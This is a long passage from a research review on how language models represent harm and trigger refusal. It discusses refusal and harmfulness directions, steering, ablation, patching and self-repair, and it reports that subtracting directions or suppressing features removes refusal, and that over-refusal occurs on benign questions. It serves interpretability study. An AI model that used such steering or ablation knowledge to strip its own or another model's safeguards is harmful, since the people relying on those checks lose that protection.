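Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting the centre of the harmless cluster from the centre of the harmful one at the end of the instruction. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction to harmless instructions made the models refuse. In their slides, they report a cosine of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2. But because both directions cause refusal, the researchers needed a task in which harmfulness and refusal would lead to different answers.

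They described a user's request to the model, asked whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual link between harm and refusal, since the model now has to use a word of agreement for harmful requests and a word that resembles a refusal for harmless ones.

| Request described in the prompt | Normal answer | Change to the activations | New answer |
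|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Making a cake | No | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Making a bomb | Certainly | Subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
| Making a bomb | Certainly | Add the refusal direction | No |

The last row is the strongest evidence that the refusal direction doesn't represent harm. If it did, adding it should have made the model more certain that a bomb is harmful. Instead, the model answered that a bomb isn't harmful, presumably because the direction promotes negative replies whatever the question.

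This also shows a limit of the test. A model that says "No" is answering the question directly and hasn't declined anything. The refusal direction might represent a decision to decline, which becomes "No" when the model can choose only between two words, or it might mainly promote words that often begin a refusal.

Reblitz-Richardson tried to repeat the test, with mixed results. Adding a harm direction to Qwen2.5-14B reversed 33% of its replies. An initial run on Llama-3.1-8B reversed 23%, but a better-controlled run matched the size of the added vector and compared it with random directions. In that run, the harm direction reversed no replies and pushed them slightly towards "safe". The causal evidence for a separate harmfulness direction is therefore stronger in Qwen than in Llama.

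The harmfulness and refusal directions are similarly separate in other models. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and the later refusal direction. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that, in a multilingual model, the change in activations that accompanies refusal has a cosine of at most 0.10 with the harm direction at every layer. That model detects harm similarly across languages but refuses unevenly, so detecting harm does not guarantee refusal. However, a small cosine doesn't show that harm detection and refusal are independent.

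### Does each topic have its own kind of harmfulness?

Zhao and colleagues also compared risk categories and found that harmfulness directions may vary from one category to another, while refusal directions are more consistent. This is what we would expect if several kinds of harm converged on one refusal signal.

However, a harmfulness direction computed for one category can easily represent the category's topic as well as harm. Suppose researchers subtract the average activations on general harmless requests from those on harmful requests about violence. The resulting direction includes whatever represents violence as a subject, as well as harm. If they do the same for fraud, the two directions will differ even if the model represents harm identically in both. To isolate harm, researchers would have to compare harmful and harmless requests about the same topic.

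*Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) describes probes for 55 subcategories of harm. Each probe was trained to distinguish ten harmful prompts from ten safe ones taken from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. The probes were all highly accurate, but a probe could achieve this by detecting the topic rather than the harm.

Wording can also mislead a probe. In the forum project *harmfulness directions in olmo*, Bryan Maruyama and Daniele Pace computed directions for categories such as violence, privacy and financial crime at many stages of training in OLMo 3 7B. Rewriting the test prompts to remove words they shared with the training prompts lowered the AUROC of early checkpoints from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories. But *harmfulness directions in olmo 1* reports that the directions for violence and privacy still scored close to the maximum in an untrained model.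 Such a model has no concept of violence, so those scores must reflect some remaining difference in the text.

The 2023 experiments on Llama 2 largely avoided this problem by using fixed wording, but they did not separate topic from harm, because a request about a bomb differs from one about a pie in both topic and harmfulness.

#### What does the refusal signal respond to?

Reblitz-Richardson tested which information affects the refusal signal in OLMo-3, using 42 pairs of closely matched requests that lead to opposite moral judgements. Copying activations from one request to the other changes the refusal signal. Copying only the part of the activations along a chosen direction shows how much of that change the direction accounts for.

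The harm direction alone carried 33% of the effect on refusal. A set of 16 moral directions, built from stories and ethical dilemmas, carried 24% of that effect but 66% of the effect on the model's moral judgements. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore seems to depend on a fairly narrow signal of harm, and much of what the model represents about right and wrong seems not to affect it.

In OLMo-3, about two thirds of the effect on refusal lay outside the harm direction. Some of it could come from topic features or features for the user's intent, which the experiment did not measure separately. OLMo-3 is also an awkward model for this test because it refused only about 17% of the most severely harmful requests in one set. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harm direction accounted for 59% of the effect on refusal and the moral directions for 85%, so the mix of information that leads to refusal probably differs between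 models.

### Writing harmful text is a separate matter

A model that represents harm in general, across topics, might also use shared machinery to produce harmful answers. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found evidence of this by deleting weights from Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Their method had four steps:

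1. They collected harmful requests and the harmful answers that a jailbroken version of each model gave.
2. They estimated how setting each weight to zero would affect the probability of those answers. The estimate is the weight multiplied by the gradient of the model's loss, which measures how unlikely it finds the answers.
3. They selected the weights that most helped to produce the answers, leaving out any that also mattered for ordinary tasks.
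4. They set the selected weights to zero and tested the model on other harmful requests.

The deleted weights made up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights in the 8-billion-weight model. After the deletion, the models produced much less harmful output under several jailbreaks, including one that removed refusal and another that supplied the first words of a harmful answer. Their performance on general tasks stayed largely intact.

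They then selected weights using one category of harm and tested the model on another, after removing prompts that belonged to both. Weights selected on malware also reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm, and adult content. The weights for malware and physical harm overlapped substantially, but weights for harmful answers hardly overlapped with those for answering trivia questions.

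This is good evidence that sexual and violent content share some of the mechanisms that produce harmful answers, but it isn't evidence that they share a trigger for refusal, because the effect remained when refusal was disabled. The modified models could still recognise harmful requests, refuse them and explain the risks. At most, the result makes a general harmfulness feature more plausible by showing that a model can group very different topics by harm.

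The two systems are connected, however. The modified models became more cautious and refused benign questions about financial advice more often. Orgad and colleagues infer that some of the deleted weights normally suppress refusal, like an "unless" term in a rule.

### One topic, several responses

In Goel and colleagues' study of suicidal posts, making the topic more explicit made engagement more likely, which should not happen if the topic itself triggers refusal. They had also found that a general refusal direction controlled refusals in two of the models.

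Eight models received the same posts. Depending on the dataset, Phi-4-mini failed to engage with 21% to 28% of them, Llama-3.1-8B with 10% to 19%, and GPT-4o-mini with 3% to 7%. Most of the others almost always engaged. These figures include both explicit refusals and replies that only referred the person elsewhere.

The researchers then added labels to the prompt that described the suicidal themes in each post. The share of Reddit posts that Llama failed to engage with fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, even though the labels made the topic clearer. If Llama refused by adding up or ORing topic features, refusals should have stayed the same or increased. The labels may have made the posts look less like requests for harmful help and more like requests for support. However, the share of replies with at least one problem, such as inaccurate information, rose from 55.5% to 71.8%, so the labels did not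 improve Llama's replies overall.

Instructions written with clinicians had a larger effect. They told the models how to acknowledge distress, check for immediate danger and help people find support, and they reduced both refusals and problems in the replies. In Phi-4-mini, they lowered the projection onto the refusal direction by about two to four standard deviations. Subtracting the same amount along this direction without the instructions cut refusals from 35.3% to 15.2% in a sample of Reddit posts chosen to include many refusals. Adding it back with the instructions present raised refusals from 1.7% to 10.5%. So the instructions worked partly by weakening the refusal signal, even though the topic had not changed.

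The results for Llama were less clear. Subtracting the shift reduced its refusals, but random shifts of the same size had similar effects, and adding the shift back did not restore refusal.

Suicide is an unusual topic because the person at risk is often the user, so a refusal that would make sense for a request about harming someone else may harm the user. A fixed weight for suicide as a topic could not capture that difference unless other features could cancel the weight.

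### A revised hypothesis

These results suggest that the topic is usually one of several inputs to a judgement of harm, along with what the user wants to do, the apparent intent and the setting. That judgement then drives refusal:

h = g(topic, act, intent, setting)

r = w·h, with refusal if r ≥ T

In a simple version, the model checks for each topic whether the user wants dangerous help with it. Weapons would contribute to harmfulness (h) only when the user wants to build or use one. The features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that combined "make" with "bomb" fit this version, as does the milder reading of the December 2023 comment, in which topics feed into a general judgement of harm. The model could still use either a sum or an OR, but it would be combining dangers into h rather than combining topics.

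The over-refusals suggest one more term. Topics may also add a little to r directly:

r = w·h + u₁f₁ + u₂f₂ + … + uₙfₙ

where each u is a small direct weight for one topic feature. Suppose that T and w are 1, every u is 0.3, and both requests below activate the drugs feature at 1.4. These numbers are invented.

- "What is LSD?" has h = 0, so r is 0.42 and the model answers.
- A request for a recipe for LSD has h = 1, so r is 1.42 and the model refuses.

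If a cautious system prompt lowers T to 0.4, the model refuses both. Llama 2 similarly refused many more definitions with its original system prompt than without it.

The original hypothesis, the revised one and the mixed version make different predictions:

| Test | Topics trigger refusal directly | Only harmfulness triggers refusal | Harmfulness plus small direct effects of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
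| Change the user's intent and keep the topic | r stays the same | r changes | r changes |
| Strengthen a topic and hold harmfulness fixed | r rises | r stays the same | r rises slightly |
| Remove harmfulness and leave a strong topic in place | The model still refuses | The model answers | The model usually answers |
| Measure harmfulness on a safe question that the model refuses | May be low | High | May be low |

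XSTest and the suicide study are strong evidence against the topic itself being the trigger, because refusal changed a great deal while the topic stayed the same. The bleach-and-ammonia example in the third test also favours a judgement of harm, because suppressing the harmful-request features stopped Claude 3.5 Haiku from refusing immediately, but this was only one prompt.

There is less evidence on the second test. Suppressing category-specific features in Llama had little effect while the shared refusal features stayed fixed. This is consistent with topics acting through a shared signal, but that signal may have been refusal itself rather than harmfulness. A better test would hold harmfulness fixed and let refusal change.

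On the last test, Zhao and colleagues' results support the mixed version, since harmless instructions that a model refused usually fell in the harmless cluster at the end of the instruction. To confirm that topics directly affect refusal, researchers would have to weaken the topic feature on those instructions and show that refusal falls while the model's judgement of harmfulness stays the same. If refusal fell only when that judgement fell too, the simpler version would be enough. The models in that study predate the ones that almost never refuse benign requests, so any direct effect of topics may be smaller in current models.

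## Do signals from several topics add up, or is one enough?

No published experiment seems to have varied two harmful topics independently in the same requests and compared the refusal signal across the combinations. The evidence on whether topics add up or combine by an OR is therefore indirect. It comes from experiments that strengthen one signal at a time, features that activate when researchers suppress others, a regression that predicts refusals, and systems in which people wrote the rule themselves.

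### Requests that involve several harms

A single request can involve several harms, such as a threat that is also hate speech. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a probe trained on prompts with such overlapping labels. The probe uses the activation at the last token of the prompt to score each of ten harm categories separately. On 982 test prompts, its average AUROC was 0.937, compared with 0.497 for a probe trained on shuffled labels. AUROC for individual categories ranged from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for hate.

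When the model begins its answer, its activations still contain information about which harms a request involves. The model may already have combined these harms by then, because the residual stream can keep information after a layer has used it. Because the labels overlap, researchers could compare refusal rates on prompts with one harm and prompts with several. But prompts with more labels may also be more severe, so a higher refusal rate on them would not prove that the harms add up.

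Khindkar and Povarova came closer to adding a second reason for refusal. They took ten questions about Gemma-2-9B's own instructions, which the model normally declines or deflects, and added the direction for harmful content at layer 20. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but its wording changed:

| Steering strength | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content-safety terms per 100 tokens | 2.55 | 3.95 | 7.11 | 9.50 | 10.37 |

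Random directions of the same size gave 1.13 to 2.16. The list of terms includes stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase comes from refusals becoming more formulaic.

The refusal rate had almost no room to rise, so this experiment can't distinguish a sum from an OR. It does show that, whatever rule triggers refusal, later layers receive more than a yes or no, because a second signal can gradually change the answer even when the model would have refused anyway.

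In another experiment, the researchers took 50 ordinary questions and set the 250 features most associated with harmful requests to their typical levels on such requests. The model refused 8 of the 50 questions. It refused 7 when they used the features associated with questions about the model's instructions, and none in 150 trials with random features. The next step would be to activate both sets at once. If each set had an independent chance of causing refusal, the model should refuse about 28% of the questions. If the two signals add up, the rate could be much higher, provided that each set alone usually leaves the model just below the threshold for refusal.

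Khindkar and Povarova also asked whether the two kinds of refusal use separate circuits or two detectors that feed one shared mechanism. They favour separate circuits because ablating the two sets of features had different effects at different depths. The effect on questions about the model's instructions was present at layer 9 and stayed small, while the effect on harmful requests appeared only in later layers.

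But two detectors could also form at different depths and then feed the same mechanism. Ablating the harmful-content features at layer 31 made the model more willing to answer questions about its instructions, by 0.65 points on a five-point scale. A shared final stage would explain this, but the 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 1.35, and the samples are too small to settle the question.

### Does refusal start at a threshold?

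Mann, Caspary and colleagues, in *Refusal Is More Than A Single Direction*, argue that a model refuses once its internal harmfulness signal passes a tipping point. Their undated write-up describes a small, informal study from a research programme at Arcadia Impact. The study focuses on Gemma-3-4B, with replications on two Gemma 2 models, a GPT-Neo model and a Qwen model. They don't say how many prompts they used. They identified refusals by keywords and checked this method on 100 responses.

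The researchers put harmful and harmless requests into the same fictional or roundabout framings, so that the model refused only some of the harmful ones (67% with one framing and 53% with the other). They then computed a harmfulness direction using Fisher's linear discriminant, which finds the direction that best separates the averages of two groups relative to the spread within each. Harmless requests had the lowest projections onto this direction, harmful requests that the model answered fell in the middle, and refused requests had the highest, though the groups overlapped somewhat for one of the framings. One would expect this order if the model refused requests above a certain level of harmfulness.

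To find the strength at which the model began to refuse, Mann and colleagues steered it along this direction and repeatedly halved the range between a strength that caused refusal and one that did not. In one example, the model explained how to bake cookies at a strength of 2.70 and refused at 2.71. They never saw intermediate behaviour, which they took as evidence of an abrupt switch inside the model.

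However, this search will always find a sharp boundary, because it counts each response as either a refusal or an answer. For example, the probability of opening with "I cannot" might rise smoothly from 10% to 90% as steering gets stronger. If the model always writes the most likely word, its response will still switch abruptly from answering to refusing, so the jump could come entirely from how the word is chosen.

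The write-up also claims that the total projection at the tipping point was nearly the same for every prompt, even though the steering needed varied greatly. If the tipping point is 1, a request that starts at 0.2 needs another 0.8 from steering, while one that starts at 0.7 needs only 0.3. This would mean that harmfulness from the text and from steering add up in one signal. But the write-up gives no figures for how constant the tipping point was, and one of its examples may contradict the claim. If the numbers printed beside the outputs are projections, the model refused at 29.2 and 30.9 but not at 39.7 or 39.9.

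Even a well-established threshold would not show how topics combine, because a harmfulness of 1 could come from one serious harm or from two mild ones that add up.

#### Does more harm lead to more refusal?

If refusal depends on a threshold, OLMo-3 should refuse more severe requests more often, but Reblitz-Richardson found no consistent increase. The refusal rates across four levels of severity were 0%, 17%, 0% and 17%. One explanation is that the model responds more to surface signs of harm in a request than to how harmful the user's intent is.

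*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) gives some evidence for a graded signal within each topic. In one set of harmful requests, the model answered 52% of those about violence and weapons, 42% about drugs and other illegal goods, and 37% with sexual content. So a harmful request on one of these topics was often not enough to cause refusal. In every harm category, four separate safety classifiers, taken together, flagged refused requests 1.13 to 1.88 times as often as answered ones. Refusal seems to depend partly on how harmful a request looks, though these classifiers don't measure the model's own internal signal.

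Reblitz-Richardson also found a ceiling that resembles a clipped sum. Copying activations along more moral directions kept increasing the effect on the model's moral judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off:

effect on refusal ≈ min(0.25, effect on moral judgement)

This ceiling limits how much refusal changes as researchers copy more directions. It doesn't describe what happens as a request becomes more harmful, so a second harmful topic could still add to the refusal signal.

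#### A stronger signal or a lower threshold?

A second topic could make refusal more likely by strengthening the harm signal or by making the model more cautious about everything. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses signal detection theory to separate a model's caution from its ability to recognise harm. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F the share of harmless ones. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. The standard formulas are

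d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A higher d′ means refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better, and a lower c means the model refuses more overall. If H is 90% and F is 10%, d′ is 2.6 and c is 0. If H rises to 96.3% and F to 21.7%, d′ stays at 2.6 but c falls to −0.5.

If the model adds up topic signals, a mild second topic that adds 0.3 to the refusal signal of every request, harmful or harmless, should have the same effect as lowering the refusal threshold by 0.3. Under a hard OR, where at least one topic must be strong enough to trigger refusal by itself, the mild topic should have no effect.

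A blank image moves the threshold even though it has no harmful topic, as the paper's title states. Researchers who add a second topic to a request should therefore include a control, comparing the topic's effect with that of an equally long neutral addition.

### Backup features can look like an OR

If a model still refuses after one topic's signal is removed, it may be combining the topics with an OR, or a backup component may have taken over through self-repair.

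Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found backups among the SAE features that influence refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Of the features they identified, 77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma were inactive on prompts where they seemed to matter. The researchers concluded that these features become active only when others are suppressed.

A sum can behave like an OR, where either feature is enough, if one feature backs up the other. Suppose the model refuses when the sum of features A and B reaches 1. On a harmful request, A is 1 and its backup, B, is 0. If B rises to 1 when a researcher removes A, the total is still 1 and the model still refuses.

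With an OR between topics, a request involving both drugs and violence should activate both topic features before anyone intervenes. But if a feature activates only after another is suppressed, it is responding to a change inside the model, because the text is the same.

Many of the backups in Llama also seem unlikely to be topic detectors. After the researchers suppressed the active features, 74% of the backups became active on template tokens, about 97% of them on the marker at the start of the text. Activation at that marker can't depend on the request, which comes later, so the suppression must have changed it. Some backups may therefore be side effects of suppressing many features at once, but they can still affect the answer. Strengthening the backups in Gemma made it describe meditation as potentially harmful and, at higher strengths, refuse to discuss it.

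#### What the factorization machine fits

Prakash and colleagues also used a factorization machine, a statistical model that gives a weight to each feature and to each pair of features:

score = w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

Here xᵢ is the strength of feature i, wᵢ is its own weight, and cᵢⱼ is the extra effect when features i and j are active together. For two features that are either on (1) or off (0), cᵢⱼ equals the interaction contrast, which is 0 for a sum, −1 for an OR (A + B − AB) and +1 for an AND.

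A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, too many to estimate a separate weight for each from a small dataset. A factorization machine instead gives each feature a short list of numbers, 20 in this study, and calculates each pair's weight from its two features' lists. This leaves only 20,000 numbers to estimate.

This method could help distinguish a sum from an OR, but Prakash and colleagues trained it to tell 521 harmful prompts from 521 ordinary ones, which it did with 98% accuracy. Its pair weights therefore describe how features differ between those two sets of prompts, and may reveal little about what triggers refusal. To study the refusal rule, researchers would have to train the method on the model's refusal signal and include prompts with several topics.

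The researchers inferred that refusal features interact nonlinearly, because the features they found with this method affected refusal on more prompts than those ranked highest by a linear probe. But the two rankings used different criteria, which could explain the result even without any interaction. The linear probe ranked features by the size of their weights, while the other method favoured features similar to those already known to influence refusal.

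#### Self-repair in other tasks

Models also compensate for missing components in tasks unrelated to refusal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer during factual recall caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that encourages backups to form by randomly switching off parts of a network during training.

The study also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the score of the most likely next token. This can reduce the effect of an ablation even if no backup exists. Suppose an attention head adds 2 to the score for "I", and a late MLP subtracts 0.5 in response. Removing the head also removes that subtraction, so the score falls by 1.5 instead of 2.

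*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this kind of compensation by comparing each attention head's direct contribution to the correct next token's score with how far that score fell when the head was ablated. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete. If refusal works similarly, removing one topic could lower the refusal signal less than a plain sum predicts, which could be mistaken for an OR. Adding weak topics avoids this problem because it removes nothing that other components could replace.

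### Fitting a weighted sum to refusals

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested something close to the summing hypothesis, although their aim was to trace how training examples change refusal. Their "symbolic policy" is a weighted sum with a threshold, not a set of logical rules. They used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small, to predict the log-probability of "I can't" from 75 SAE features in layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B. They chose the threshold that best separated refused from answered prompts in the training data.

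| Test prompts | Accuracy of the weighted sum | Accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless | 69.6% | 68.0% |
| Harmful only | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| Harmful only, half of them refused | 63.9% | 50.0% |

The sum predicted refusals only slightly better than guessing on the first two sets, and moderately better on the third. This only weakly supports the hypothesis, but it doesn't favour an OR either, because the researchers did not fit one to the same features. Important features may also be missing from the 75, or may form only in later layers. The log-probability of "I can't" covers only about 88% of the model's refusals.

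The weights don't reliably show how important each topic is. Most of the weights largest in magnitude were negative, including those for some features that respond to harmful content. One such feature responds to requests to characterise religious or ethnic groups. The model refused 36.9% of prompts that activated the feature moderately but only 26.7% of those that activated it strongly. Habibi and colleagues attribute this to the model not reliably refusing such requests. The largest positive weight belonged to a feature for general information requests, even though that feature was negatively correlated with refusal in the raw data. The researchers think this weight offset the negative ones in the regression.

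### Rules that people build

The hand-built OR in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* gives the condition vector for each category its own similarity threshold:

refuse if similarity to hate speech > θ₁ or similarity to sexual content > θ₂

Each condition can use the layer where its category is easiest to detect. With a single condition for harmful requests in general, the basic method raised the rate at which Hermes 2 Pro, a model based on Llama 3, refused harmful requests from 19.3% to 83.3%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. Rules that added refusal to some categories while removing it from others sometimes interfered with each other.

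The system implements a hard OR because it adds the refusal vector once, however many conditions match. If each matching condition added its own copy of the vector, the same parts would produce a sum. Both rules are therefore easy to build from a model's existing representations, but that does not show which one ordinary refusal training produces.

In *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control*, Alagharu, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned to write a special token naming the type of refusal, such as violence or self-harm, before its response. They found a separable direction for each category. They steered the model with these directions individually or with a learned mixture of them, which is closer to a weighted sum. Both methods increased refusals of harmful requests and reduced refusals of harmless ones.

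Even if a model keeps its categories separate until the output, the way it chooses a token can make them add up. Suppose the model must begin with either a normal answer or one of these refusal tokens, and only the normal answer and the violence token are likely, with equal scores. The chance of refusal is then 50%. If the token for illegal activity gets the same score too, two of the three equally likely options are refusals, so the chance rises to 67%, compared with 75% for a soft OR of two 50% chances.

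The separate directions in this model are unsurprising because it was trained to name the category. A model trained only to refuse, without naming the category, has less need for separate directions.

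## What can a jump between layers show about where topics are combined?

The December 2023 comment cited "sudden jumps" in a graph as evidence that topics are combined "around layer 21". A jump shows that something changed at that depth, but these experiments could not show topics being combined, because each prompt named only one object, such as a bomb or a pie. Even if layer 21 adds a weapons signal to a drugs signal, the drugs signal is zero in a prompt about a bomb, so the graph looks the same as if the layer only passed on the weapons signal.

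### Which graph jumps?

The comment refers only to "the graph above", and the graphs in *Refusal mechanisms* are maps of patching results. On the map for the whole residual stream, only the last token has a signal in late layers. The maps for attention outputs and single heads mainly concern the opening bracket, where most of the effect comes from layers 5 to 10. A jump near layer 21 is therefore most likely at the last token on the residual stream map, although the post doesn't say which layer that signal starts at.

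A jump at the last token on this map can only come from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. An MLP can't cause one because it processes each position separately. If researchers copy the last token's activation from just before an MLP in the harmful run, the MLP gets the same input as in that run and produces the same output, so the result is the same as copying the activation from just after the MLP.

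This is a problem for the guess, because an OR needs a nonlinear step and MLPs are the obvious place for one. If an MLP at layer 21 turned signals for sex, drugs and violence into one trigger at the last token, the map would stay flat at that layer. A plain sum could show up as a jump, because attention heads that bring several topic signals to the last token also add them there. But researchers would need prompts with at least two topics to see it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* warns that different corrupted prompts give different information. For example, swapping "bomb" for "pie" shows only where the model carries the difference between the two.

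### Four ways to follow a signal through the layers

Researchers draw graphs by layer from four different measurements, and a jump means something different in each.

| Measurement | What researchers do | What a jump can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection by layer | Measure how far the activation extends along the refusal direction after each layer | The signal along that direction grew | Whether the model uses the signal, and whether everything else grew too |
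| Contribution of each block | Measure how much each attention or MLP output adds along a direction | Which block wrote the increase | What the block was responding to |
| Patching by layer | Copy an activation from a harmful run into a harmless one | That position now holds information that can cause refusal | Whether the model computed the information there or moved it there |
| Reading activations as output words (the "logit lens") | Apply the model's final output step to an intermediate activation | Refusal words have become readable | Whether the model decided earlier, in another form |

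The top two are closely related, because each block adds its output to the residual stream:

projection after layer ℓ = projection at the start + contributions of all blocks up to layer ℓ

A jump in the projection therefore means that some block made a large contribution, but a block that contributes very little can still matter a good deal. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) studied how Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, handles politically sensitive questions. A signal that detects the sensitive content forms at layers 15 and 16. One attention head at layer 17 then acts as a gate that helps start the refusal, and heads at layers 22 and 23 strengthen the signal.

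The gate head supplies less than 1% of the direct effect on the output and ranks 292nd of the model's 1,152 heads. But when Frank removed it, the contributions of five of the six later heads tested fell. A reader relying on a graph of contributions would have picked out the last layers and overlooked the gate head in layer 17.

However, the gate alone does not fully control refusal. In Phi-4-mini, intervening on the equivalent head left 32 of 33 refusals in place, while intervening on ten heads across several layers left only 8. Frank also found that MLPs supplied about 23% of the direct effect in Qwen on a varied set of prompts, and more on prompts about a single topic. The analysis did not break the MLPs down into features, so it would not have shown how topics combine there, if they do.

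### Four measurements of one small model

Tan made all four measurements on the same 18-layer chat model in *Analysing the Refusal Circuit in Gemma 2b IT*, a small project written as an application to a research mentoring programme. Most of the project used three pairs of prompts, with one word changed within each pair: assembling a bomb or a table, starting a gang or a business, and selling drugs or clothes.

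| Measurement | What Tan found | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | The gap between harmful and harmless prompts grew steadily | 3 to 12 |
| Contributions | MLPs wrote most of the gap, with a smaller part from attention in layers 3 to 8 | 6 to 12 |
| Patching | The effect moved gradually from the harmful word to the last token | 6 to 12 |
| Reading activations as output words | Harmful prompts increasingly favoured "I", which usually opens a refusal | After 12 |

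None of these results shows a single layer at which the model switches to refusal. Looking only at the output words would place the important work after layer 12, but the projection gap has stopped growing by then. The two measures probably reflect different parts of the process. Late MLPs were still necessary for refusal in the patching tests, but they seem to turn an existing signal into words.

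Tan also found eight heads in the middle layers that attend from the last token directly to the harmful word. Replacing their outputs with those from the harmless prompts moved the refusal score 90% of the way to its harmless level, and the model stopped refusing. But replacing the same heads' outputs did not reduce refusals on a more varied set of prompts. The layers where information moves may therefore depend on the prompt's format, and the 2023 experiments on Llama 2 relied mainly on one format.

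When Tan removed the refusal direction at layer 5, it returned to nearly its original strength in later layers. Tan attributes this to self-repair. But the model writes most of this signal after layer 5, so it should return even if no component compensated for the loss. Tan considered the project largely a negative result, because many components contributed to refusal and no clear circuit emerged.

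### Other reasons for a sudden rise

The residual stream gets larger with depth, which can make any signal in it look stronger. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains why. If each layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the total after 25 layers has a length of about 5. Another vector of length 1 would hardly change it, so later layers have to write larger vectors to have much effect. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that the length grows roughly exponentially with depth in the models it examined.

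Suppose the residual stream has a length of 50 at layer 10 and 200 at layer 21, and its projection onto the refusal direction grows from 5 to 20. The projection has quadrupled but is still a tenth of the stream's length. Each block rescales its input before using it, so the refusal signal may have no more influence at layer 21 than at layer 10.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B, the amount each layer adds relative to the size of the residual stream drops sharply near the middle and stays low until the last few layers. So a graph of a signal unrelated to refusal could bend at the same depths.

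Probes are less sensitive to this problem than raw projections. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) compared probes for sentence structure on raw and rescaled activations. The best scores were almost identical (0.7755 and 0.7741), and larger differences appeared only in the deepest layers, where the stream's length grows sharply.

A projection can also rise because the model's representation turns towards the direction the researchers chose. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) gives an example from three models that pass text through the same layers several times. After one pass, a probe trained at that depth separated harmful from harmless prompts with scores of 0.960 to 0.982, where 1 is perfect. The refusal direction from the end of the process, applied to the same activations, scored only 0.880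 to 0.966. The information was already in the activations, but partly along other directions. A graph of projections onto the final direction would therefore make the signal appear later than it did.

Something similar may happen as a model prepares its output. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* describes refusal as a series of features that begin with the words of the request and end as scores for output words. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are closest in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones. This may be because the late refusal direction has more to do with the wording of the answer than with harm. If so, a late jump along it could mean only that "I cannot" has become more likely.

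Reading activations as words can make grammatical effects look like refusal. When Tan applied this method to harmful prompts alone, early layers seemed to produce most of the refusal score, probably because "I" is a natural way to begin almost any answer. The late rise in the table above appeared only after Tan subtracted the results for harmless prompts.

Finally, the score can turn a gradual change into a jump. Suppose a refusal signal s rises by 1 at each layer, from 4 to 8, and the chance of refusal is 1/(1 + e^(−3(s − 6))).

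| Refusal signal | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of refusal | 0.2% | 5% | 50% | 95% | 99.8% |

Nearly all of the change in refusal happens over two layers, though the signal rises at a constant rate. Tan saw a milder version of this. When Tan set the projection at layer 10 to values from 0 to 12, the refusal score rose smoothly, but clear refusals appeared in the text only at about 6. Harmless prompts normally had projections of about 4 and harmful ones about 11.

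The 2023 experiments avoided part of this problem by using raw logits instead of probabilities or a count of refusals. Still, the difference between the logits for "Sorry" and "Sure" is a rough measure, and *a replication of the initial experiments on the 'Refusal Mechanism'* called it "quite lossy". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) examined how the choice of score and of corrupted prompts affects patching results, because researchers had reached little consensus on either. A jump that appears with only one score is weak evidence about the model.

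### How good is the guess of layer 21?

The jump most likely occurs because information about the request finishes reaching the last token at around that depth. Layer 21 is about two thirds of the way through Llama-2-7b-chat's 32 layers. In Tan's model, patching the last token had its full effect after layer 12 of 18, which is also two thirds of the way through. Depths don't always match between models, but a jump on the residual stream map has to come from attention either way.

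Other results for Llama 2 point to earlier layers. The six heads that promote refusal are in layers 5 to 10, and *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* selected a refusal direction from layer 14 for this model. Adding that direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, so a signal that can cause refusal exists well before layer 21.

Topics could still combine at layer 21 if harmfulness is one of several inputs to an OR there, because strengthening it at layer 14 would still trigger the OR later. But this requires taking the comment literally, with sex and drugs as separate triggers alongside harmfulness. If topics instead contribute to a judgement of harm, as most of the evidence suggests, they must combine before that judgement is complete, probably somewhere in the first 10 to 15 layers of Llama 2. The guess may therefore be roughly right about when the last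 token is ready to produce a refusal, but almost no evidence supports it as the place where topics combine.

### Where signals grow and where interventions work

The layer where a signal looks strongest may not be the layer where changing it has the most effect. Habibi and colleagues compared the effects of interventions at several layers of Llama-3.2-3B and chose layer 10 for their analysis, where adding the refusal direction caused refusal in 94% of cases.

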